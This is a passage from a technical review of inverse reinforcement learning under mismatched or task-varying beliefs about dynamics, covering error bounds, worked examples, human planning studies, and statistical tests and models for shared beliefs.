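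A state-only reward prevents the error in the two-room example. Whether room 2 is worth 1.00 or 1.17 more than room 1, a policy that spends more discounted time there is better, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way and the distance between them is zero. Skalse and Abate mention that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction. With three rooms, as in the earlier example, a wrong belief can change the ranking of policies even when rewards are state-only.

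Under their distance, some nearly harmless mistakes also count as serious. If one person very slightly prefers room 1 and another very slightly prefers room 2, both will choose almost at random. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of choice can reliably tell such people apart after a small disturbance to the policy. Confusing them counts as the largest possible error, even though neither would lose much from ending up in the wrong room, because the distance doesn't depend on how strong a preference is.

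### Which assumptions separate the results

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, reach a more reassuring conclusion by studying performance instead of the reward itself. An expert demonstrates a task in one environment, and a learner has to perform it in another with slightly different dynamics. The learner finds a state-only reward whose soft-optimal policy visits each state as often as the expert did. Compared with a learner whose demonstrations come from its own environment, it loses at most

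γ R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

In Viano and colleagues' example, a good state is worth 1 per step forever and a bad state is worth −1. The action that leads to the good state fails 5% of the time in the expert's environment and never fails in the learner's. To match the expert's visits, the learner deliberately goes to the bad state 5% of the time. With γ = 0.9, it loses 0.9 out of a possible 9. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, but it allows a loss of 9 here, because it has two factors of 1/(1 − γ) and the loss in the example has only one.

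Wei and colleagues' bound for their joint method depends on the horizon in a similar way. It multiplies errors in the estimated policy by 1/(1 − γ), but errors in the estimated dynamics by 1/(1 − γ)².

| Result | What the researcher may infer | What counts as an error | Guarantee for nearly correct dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, reassuring | The only best-fitting θ, with curvature of at least c | Distance between true and inferred θ | Error shrinks to zero with the mismatch |
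| Skalse and Abate | Any reward that fits | Ranking policies differently | No distance below 0.5 |
| Viano and colleagues | Any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's visits | Performance lost in the learner's environment | Loss shrinks to zero with the mismatch |

Both reassuring results rule out harm from huge reward terms that don't show up in the person's behavior. Hong and colleagues assume that such terms would change the person's choices. Viano and colleagues' learner uses the inferred reward with the same dynamics used to fit that reward, so every reward that reproduces the visits performs equally well. The true reward also can't contain a huge term unless R_max, and therefore the bound, is huge too. Skalse and Abate, by contrast, allow any reward that fits, however large.

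Viano and colleagues' guarantee doesn't directly apply to false beliefs, because it concerns an expert who is right about one environment and a learner who acts in another. A person with a false belief acts in the real environment but plans as if it were different. An assistant that fits a reward using B and then plans with P also violates the condition that made the ambiguity harmless.

A researcher who assumes a shared belief can limit the error in the inferred rewards by fixing the values. If they know the reward and the believed consequences of one action in every state, they can determine V_k, and the error obeys the simple bound even when the other rewards are unrestricted. If they know neither, and rewards may depend on the action, even a tiny difference between B_k and B allows arbitrarily large errors.

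### Judging the error by what the reward is for

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors in an inferred reward affect decisions in a new environment. The obvious method infers the reward first and then plans with it as though it were exact. To a first approximation, the error in the new environment is then proportional to the error from the first stage. Solving the equations for both environments together removes this first-order effect.

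This helps with noise from limited data, but not with a belief that varies between tasks. Hao and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans with the correct dynamics, and prove that both methods give the same answer with unlimited data. If the demonstrator's belief in the demonstration task differed from the one the researcher assumed, both methods would converge on the same wrong reward.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead accept that the data may be consistent with many rewards. They choose the decision that minimizes the worst-case loss over those rewards, and call this minimum the "uninformativeness" of the data for that decision. Unlike Skalse and Abate's distance, which applies to rewards in general, this measure depends on how someone will use the answer.

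The same calculation can allow for small differences in belief. Suppose the researcher is sure only that Ana thinks "go" works between 4% and 6% of the time. Her log-odds of 0.31 then imply that room 2 is worth between 0.89 and 1.17 more per step. The safest single estimate is 1.03, which is wrong by at most 0.14.

Suppose an assistant can move Ana permanently from room 1 to room 2, and that she will otherwise stay in room 1 for good. The move takes effect at the next step, so with γ = 0.9 it is worth nine times the difference in reward, or between 8.0 and 10.6. If moving her carries a penalty of 5, the assistant should do it whatever she believes within that range. If the penalty is 10, the assistant could lose up to 2.0 by moving her or up to 0.6 by leaving her where she is. Under Lazzati and Metelli's rule, it would leave her in room 1.

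## Whether people keep one belief across tasks, and how to test and relax the assumption

People probably keep roughly the same belief about the dynamics when they do similar tasks with the same controls in one sitting. The belief is less likely to stay the same when they are still learning, when different tasks draw their attention to different things, or when they have special habits for some situations. A researcher can test for some of these changes and use a model that allows for them, but allowing the belief to vary more makes data from one task less useful for inferring the belief in another.

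### When one belief is plausible

The nine Lunar Lander tasks are a favourable case for assuming one shared belief, because only the landing site changes while the engines and the screen stay the same. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong, but they still find it reasonable that people plan in the same way for variations of one task.

The players' own ratings also suggest that they weren't learning quickly. Reddy and colleagues asked them to rate the statement "I improved over time" from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, and the average for unassisted play was 3.08. Players crashed often, but their average rating for "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" was 4.58. People who don't notice a mistake have little reason to correct it. These ratings are only impressions, though, and Reddy and colleagues expected enough learning that they varied the order of the two conditions.

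People also tend to stick with a way of seeing a problem. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, ran two online studies with 377 and 294 adults. Participants navigated mazes with notched blocks, as Mark Ho describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The notches were useless at first, so people treated the blocks as solid, and they often kept doing so in later mazes where a notch offered a shortcut.

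This persistence makes a shared belief more plausible for tasks done in a row, but it also means the belief can depend on the order of the tasks. Someone who started with the useful notches might plan differently in the same maze.

### People learn as they go

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone controlling a robot arm for the first time. The person may think the arm has no inertia, but sees it lag as soon as they try to move it. In a user study, the paper's method used the robot's movements to help people get better at controlling it.

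The more experience a belief rests on, the more slowly it changes. Ana, from the two-room example, thinks the "go" button works 5% of the time, but it really works half the time. Suppose her belief carries as much weight as 100 presses, five of which worked. If she then presses the button 20 times and it works ten times, her estimate rises to 15/120, or 12.5%. If her belief carried the weight of 1,000 presses, her estimate would rise only to 5.9%.

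This is why Reddy and colleagues' practice period makes their assumption more plausible. But someone who learned only by counting outcomes would end up with an accurate belief, so a mistake that persists after long practice must have another cause. Tian and colleagues mention that people may miss part of what happens when there is too much to take in, or may consistently over- or underestimate.

### People plan with a simplified picture

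Even someone who knows exactly how the world works may leave parts of it out when planning. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, using mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven other obstacles. In the first experiment, they analysed data from 161 people, who each moved a dot to the goal in twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

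Their model assumes that a person plans with only some of the obstacles, so the person's believed dynamics let the dot pass through the rest. The person chooses the set that maximises

(value of the resulting plan in the real maze) − (number of obstacles included)

Each step costs 1. Leaving out an obstacle is therefore worthwhile if it lengthens the route by less than one step.

The model predicted the ratings well. Rated awareness rose by 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each standard deviation increase in an obstacle's predicted chance of inclusion. The increase was 0.12 in a version with 162 people, where the obstacles vanished after the first step so that people had to plan in advance.

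Other experiments tested whether people just remember the obstacles they saw or passed. Ho and colleagues designed mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it, and asked 78 people who had planned routes through them to recall where the obstacles had been. They also tested 88 people who looked at the same patterns without planning and 80 who followed a trail of crumbs through the mazes. The model still helped explain the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered.

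These results make it likely that believed dynamics vary with the task, but they don't show that the goal alone causes the variation. The start, the goal and the obstacles all changed in every maze, so no participant planned for two goals in the same layout. Awareness ratings are also an indirect measure of the transition probabilities a person plans with.

A simplification like this may do little harm to reward inference. If the person picks the best three of the seven obstacles to consider, ignoring the other four lengthens the route by at most four steps. Often the route stays the same, because the ignored obstacles are out of the way. A researcher who fits one belief containing every obstacle would then predict nearly the moves the person makes.

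Two follow-ups from 2026 suggest that the choice of obstacles is less systematic. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, reanalysed all nine of Ho and colleagues' experimental measures. In their model, people imagine moving along a route, add an obstacle to their mental picture when they are about to run into it, and gradually forget obstacles they have passed.

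In two experiments, people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse while planning. The new model's predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with how many people uncovered each obstacle, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the original model. In a memory test, the two models' correlations were almost equal, at 0.95 and 0.93. If Chen and colleagues are right, a person's planning model depends on which route they happen to imagine first, so the same person could plan with different dynamics on two attempts at the same maze.

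The layout of the screen matters too. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) found that people were more aware of an obstacle when they were also aware of its nearest neighbours, even after accounting for how useful the obstacle was to the plan. They replicated this in the laboratory while tracking eye movements. The effect varied considerably between people, so researchers can't assume everyone simplifies a task in the same way.

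### People have rules of thumb for particular situations

Shah and colleagues expect people's biases to differ between tasks because of such rules, but their experiments couldn't test this. They discuss people's tendencies to overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind and of recent events. Both tendencies depend so much on context that they had no obvious equivalent in the grid maps. The simulated people were instead overconfident or underconfident in the same way on every map.

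In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) suggest how such a habit could arise. Someone who has driven for years in North Dakota may look out for ice by default, while someone from southern California may ignore it. In the paper's simulation, ice makes a car slip sideways 40% of the time. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice drives over one patch as though it weren't slippery but avoids another, so no single probability of slipping describes both decisions.

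They also tried to explain this kind of driving with an unusual reward instead, by fitting a bonus for driving on ice along with the driver's noise and patience. The simulated driver had used two patches about equally, but the fitted driver used only the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This failure depends on the limited rewards they allowed, because a reward that could take any value for each action in each position would have matched the driver's choice frequencies.

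There is less direct evidence for this third problem than for the other two. The driving study used only simulated drivers, and the human maze studies covered only one kind of task.

### Testing the rank of the log-odds

If rewards depend only on the state, a researcher can test for a shared belief without knowing the rewards. The matrix of log-odds L equals γDV, where D holds the differences between actions in believed transition probabilities and V holds the state values. Each row of D sums to zero, so D has rank at most |S| − 1. If the same D applies to every task, L also has rank at most |S| − 1.

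With two rooms the limit is 1, so the ratio of the log-odds in room 2 to those in room 1 must be the same in every task. Ana's log-odds of "go" are 0.31 in room 1 and −0.31 in room 2, a ratio of −1. If she cares more about room 2 in another task, both numbers move further from zero but their ratio stays the same. If she instead believes in the second task that "go" works 4% of the time in room 1 and still 5% in room 2, her log-odds become 0.26 and −0.32, and the ratio changes to −1.25.

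The test misses many other changes. If Ana's estimate falls to 4% in both rooms, the ratio is still −1, and the researcher will attribute her weaker response to a weaker preference. The ratio also stays at −1 if she comes to think the two buttons have swapped effects. In general, the test can't detect a change that replaces D with DM, for the same reason that the choices never reveal M.

It can also fail when the belief hasn't changed. If each "go" reduces Ana's reward by 0.5, her log-odds are −0.16 and −0.84, a ratio of about 5. A researcher who wrongly assumes her reward depends only on the state would conclude that she had changed her mind about the buttons.

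The test needs many tasks if the belief is unrestricted. On a grid of 49 squares with four buttons, the rank limit is 48, so any behaviour in up to 48 tasks passes. Each further task adds 147 log-odds but only 48 unknown values, so the behaviour must satisfy 99 more constraints to pass.

The test needs fewer tasks if we restrict what the person could believe. Suppose the person can also stay put, walls surround the grid, and the person thinks a button moves them at most one square. In a corner there are then only three possible next squares, so the four log-odds of the buttons against staying put have a rank of at most 2, and three tasks can reveal a change in belief.

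Log-odds estimated from real choices contain sampling noise, so the matrix nearly always has full rank. The researcher therefore has to test whether a matrix of the permitted rank fits the choices almost as well as an unrestricted one. Detecting the change from −1 to −1.25 at two standard errors would require about 15,000 decisions in each room in each task.

### Testing with known rewards

Anchor tasks allow stronger tests. If Ana's estimate falls from 5% to 4% in both rooms while the difference in reward stays at 1, her log-odds in room 1 fall from 0.31 to 0.26. The rank test cannot detect this change, but a researcher who knows the rewards can, with about 8,000 decisions per room in each task.

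One approach is to fit the belief to all but one anchor task and predict the choices in the task left out. In the earlier example of ten lander tasks, the player has a different belief only in the tenth, where more is at stake. The player fires 43% of the time in that task. A belief fitted to all ten tasks predicts half the time, and a belief fitted to the other nine predicts 57%.

Leaving the task out doubles both the error in the predicted log-odds and the uncertainty, so the evidence of a change is no stronger, but the researcher learns how wrong the belief would be in a new task of that kind. The tasks left out should therefore resemble those in which the researcher plans to use the belief. *Supervised Reward Inference* notes a similar limit on methods that learn from behaviour with known rewards, which require the training and later behaviour to come from the same distribution.

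A researcher can also compare how likely the choices are under one shared belief and under a separate belief for each task. Separate beliefs always fit at least as well, so the comparison has to account for their extra parameters, of which there are nine in the lander example. To reject the shared belief at the usual 5% level, twice the improvement in log-likelihood must exceed 16.9. With 100 decisions per task, this test would detect the player's unusual belief only about one time in five.

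A researcher who suspected the tenth task in advance could give only that task its own belief. The threshold would then be 3.8, and the test would succeed about half the time. Choosing the task after seeing the data would make false alarms more common.

A test can fail even if the belief stayed the same, because the player became more careful when more was at stake or because the researcher has the reward slightly wrong. A test can also pass after the belief has changed. If Ana adopted Ben's belief halfway through, her choices would stay the same in every anchor task whose reward depends only on the state and the action. If rewards are unknown and may depend on the action, none of these comparisons works, because one shared belief can fit any behaviour perfectly.

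### Repeating an early task at the end

The simplest check for learning is to repeat one of the first tasks at the end. If the reward and the belief haven't changed, the person's choice probabilities shouldn't have either. The researcher doesn't need to know the reward or solve any equations.

If a person repeats a task and behaves differently the second time, they may have learned something, or they may be tired or bored. Their belief may still have varied between the two runs even if their behavior matches. For example, someone who ignores an obstacle whenever they pursue a particular goal will ignore it both times. Repeating a task therefore detects lasting changes over time, but detecting beliefs that depend on the task requires comparing different tasks.

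### Letting beliefs vary around a common one

A hierarchical model assumes that each task has its own belief B_k, drawn from a distribution around a common belief B. For a table of probabilities, a convenient choice is

B_k(· | s, a) ~ Dirichlet(κB(· | s, a))

The Dirichlet distribution produces random sets of probabilities that add up to one, and κ controls how close they stay to B. If B gives an outcome a 5% chance and κ is 474, the chance in a typical task differs from 5% by about one percentage point.

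Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's method for sampling rewards would also work here if each set of draws included a common belief B, a value of κ and a belief B_k for each task. The program weights each set by how well it predicts the recorded actions. But with many tasks, almost every set fits at least one task badly, so a few sets get nearly all the weight. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf suggest alternatives that improve a set of draws step by step.

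The price of this flexibility is easiest to see with a single believed probability. Let σ be the standard error of its estimate from one anchor task and τ the standard deviation of the true belief between tasks. With K anchor tasks and a known τ, the variance of the prediction for a new task is

τ² + (σ² + τ²)/K

Adding more anchor tasks shrinks the second term but not the first. If the new task's reward is unknown and unrestricted, the person's choices in that task can't reduce this uncertainty.

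In the lander game, 400 decisions with a difference of 4 between the pads give σ = 2.8 percentage points. For ten such anchor tasks, the results are:

| Spread of belief between tasks, τ (points) | Value of the other nine tasks, in tasks | Standard error in an anchor task (points) | Standard error in a new task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
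| 10 | 0.07 | 2.7 | 10.5 |

The second column measures how much the other nine anchor tasks reveal about the belief in the tenth. They provide nine tasks' worth of information if the belief is identical everywhere, but less than one task's worth if the spread is three points. As the spread grows, the standard error in an anchor task approaches 2.8, which is what the researcher would get from that task alone. In a new task with an unknown reward, the researcher cannot fall back on an estimate from that task alone.

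The researcher also has to estimate τ. With ten tasks, the estimated variance between them has a standard error of almost half its value. A true spread of one point raises that variance by only 13%, so ten tasks are too few to distinguish it from no spread. The researcher's prior on τ then largely determines how much the tasks share.

### Grouping tasks

If a person has a few distinct beliefs about the dynamics, such as one for icy roads and one for dry roads, a single distribution around an average belief describes them poorly. A clustered model instead assumes a small number of beliefs and assigns each task to one of them. The program alternates between fitting a belief to each group of tasks and recalculating the probability that each task belongs to each group. The researcher can choose the number of groups by testing how well the model predicts the person's behavior in tasks left out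 of the fit.

Every group needs its own anchor tasks. For an unrestricted belief about 49 squares, one group needs 48 anchor tasks, so three groups need 144. Choices in a new task with an unknown, unrestricted reward fit every group's belief equally well, so the researcher has to assign the task to a group by something visible, such as the weather or the controls.

### Letting the belief drift

If a person is learning, the researcher can model how their belief changes instead of fitting a separate belief to each task. Tian and colleagues write the belief at each moment as a function of the starting belief and everything the person has done and seen since. They choose the starting belief and learning rule that together make the recorded actions most likely.

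If a person's belief can change with experience, the recorded next states help predict it, because the outcome of one action affects what the person will believe before the next. They have no such use when the belief is fixed. In the example of Ana's 100 remembered presses, the only parameter the model needs besides her starting belief is the weight of her past experience.

The main difficulty is computation, because every change in belief creates a new planning problem. Tian and colleagues avoid this by approximating the believed physics with linear equations and the reward with a quadratic function, which gives a formula for the person's choices. They also assume that people plan as though their current belief will not change. Someone who presses a button just to find out what it does violates this assumption, and a program that also estimated rewards might wrongly assign a reward to pressing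 it.

If the researcher has no learning rule, they can model the belief as drifting randomly between tasks, so that older tasks gradually become less informative about the current belief. If the belief moves by about one percentage point each time, and each anchor task again has a standard error of 2.8 points, the uncertainty about the belief in the next task never falls below 1.8 points, however many anchor tasks came before.

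### Sharing the habit instead of the belief

Banerjee and colleagues let the belief differ between scenarios but assume that the same habits of attention produce it each time. A driver is more likely to plan with a given set of objects if that set leads to a good plan, contains few objects, and suits the driver's habits. Each habit, such as a tendency to notice or ignore ice, has a weight that stays the same in every scenario. The researcher estimates the weights by averaging over the sets of objects the driver might have had in mind.

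The test used 1,000 simulated drivers, with five drives in each of 25 scenarios. The method recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well, but the weight for parked cars less accurately, because the penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers pay attention to parked cars whatever their habits. In a more realistic simulator, 80 drives, or about 12 minutes of driving, were enough to recover three other habits.

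This keeps more of the benefit of many tasks than fitting a separate belief for each task, but only if the researcher lists the right habits in advance. It also takes more computation, since a maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible sets of obstacles, each with its own plan. Banerjee and colleagues assume known rewards and leave estimating rewards and habits together to future work. That will be harder because what a person pays attention to depends on what they want, so the unknown reward affects the belief as well as the choices.

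Researchers could reduce this difficulty by measuring attention directly. In the experiments where people uncovered obstacles with the mouse, the recordings show which obstacles each person had seen before moving. If someone never uncovered an obstacle, they can't have planned around its actual position, whatever their reward was.
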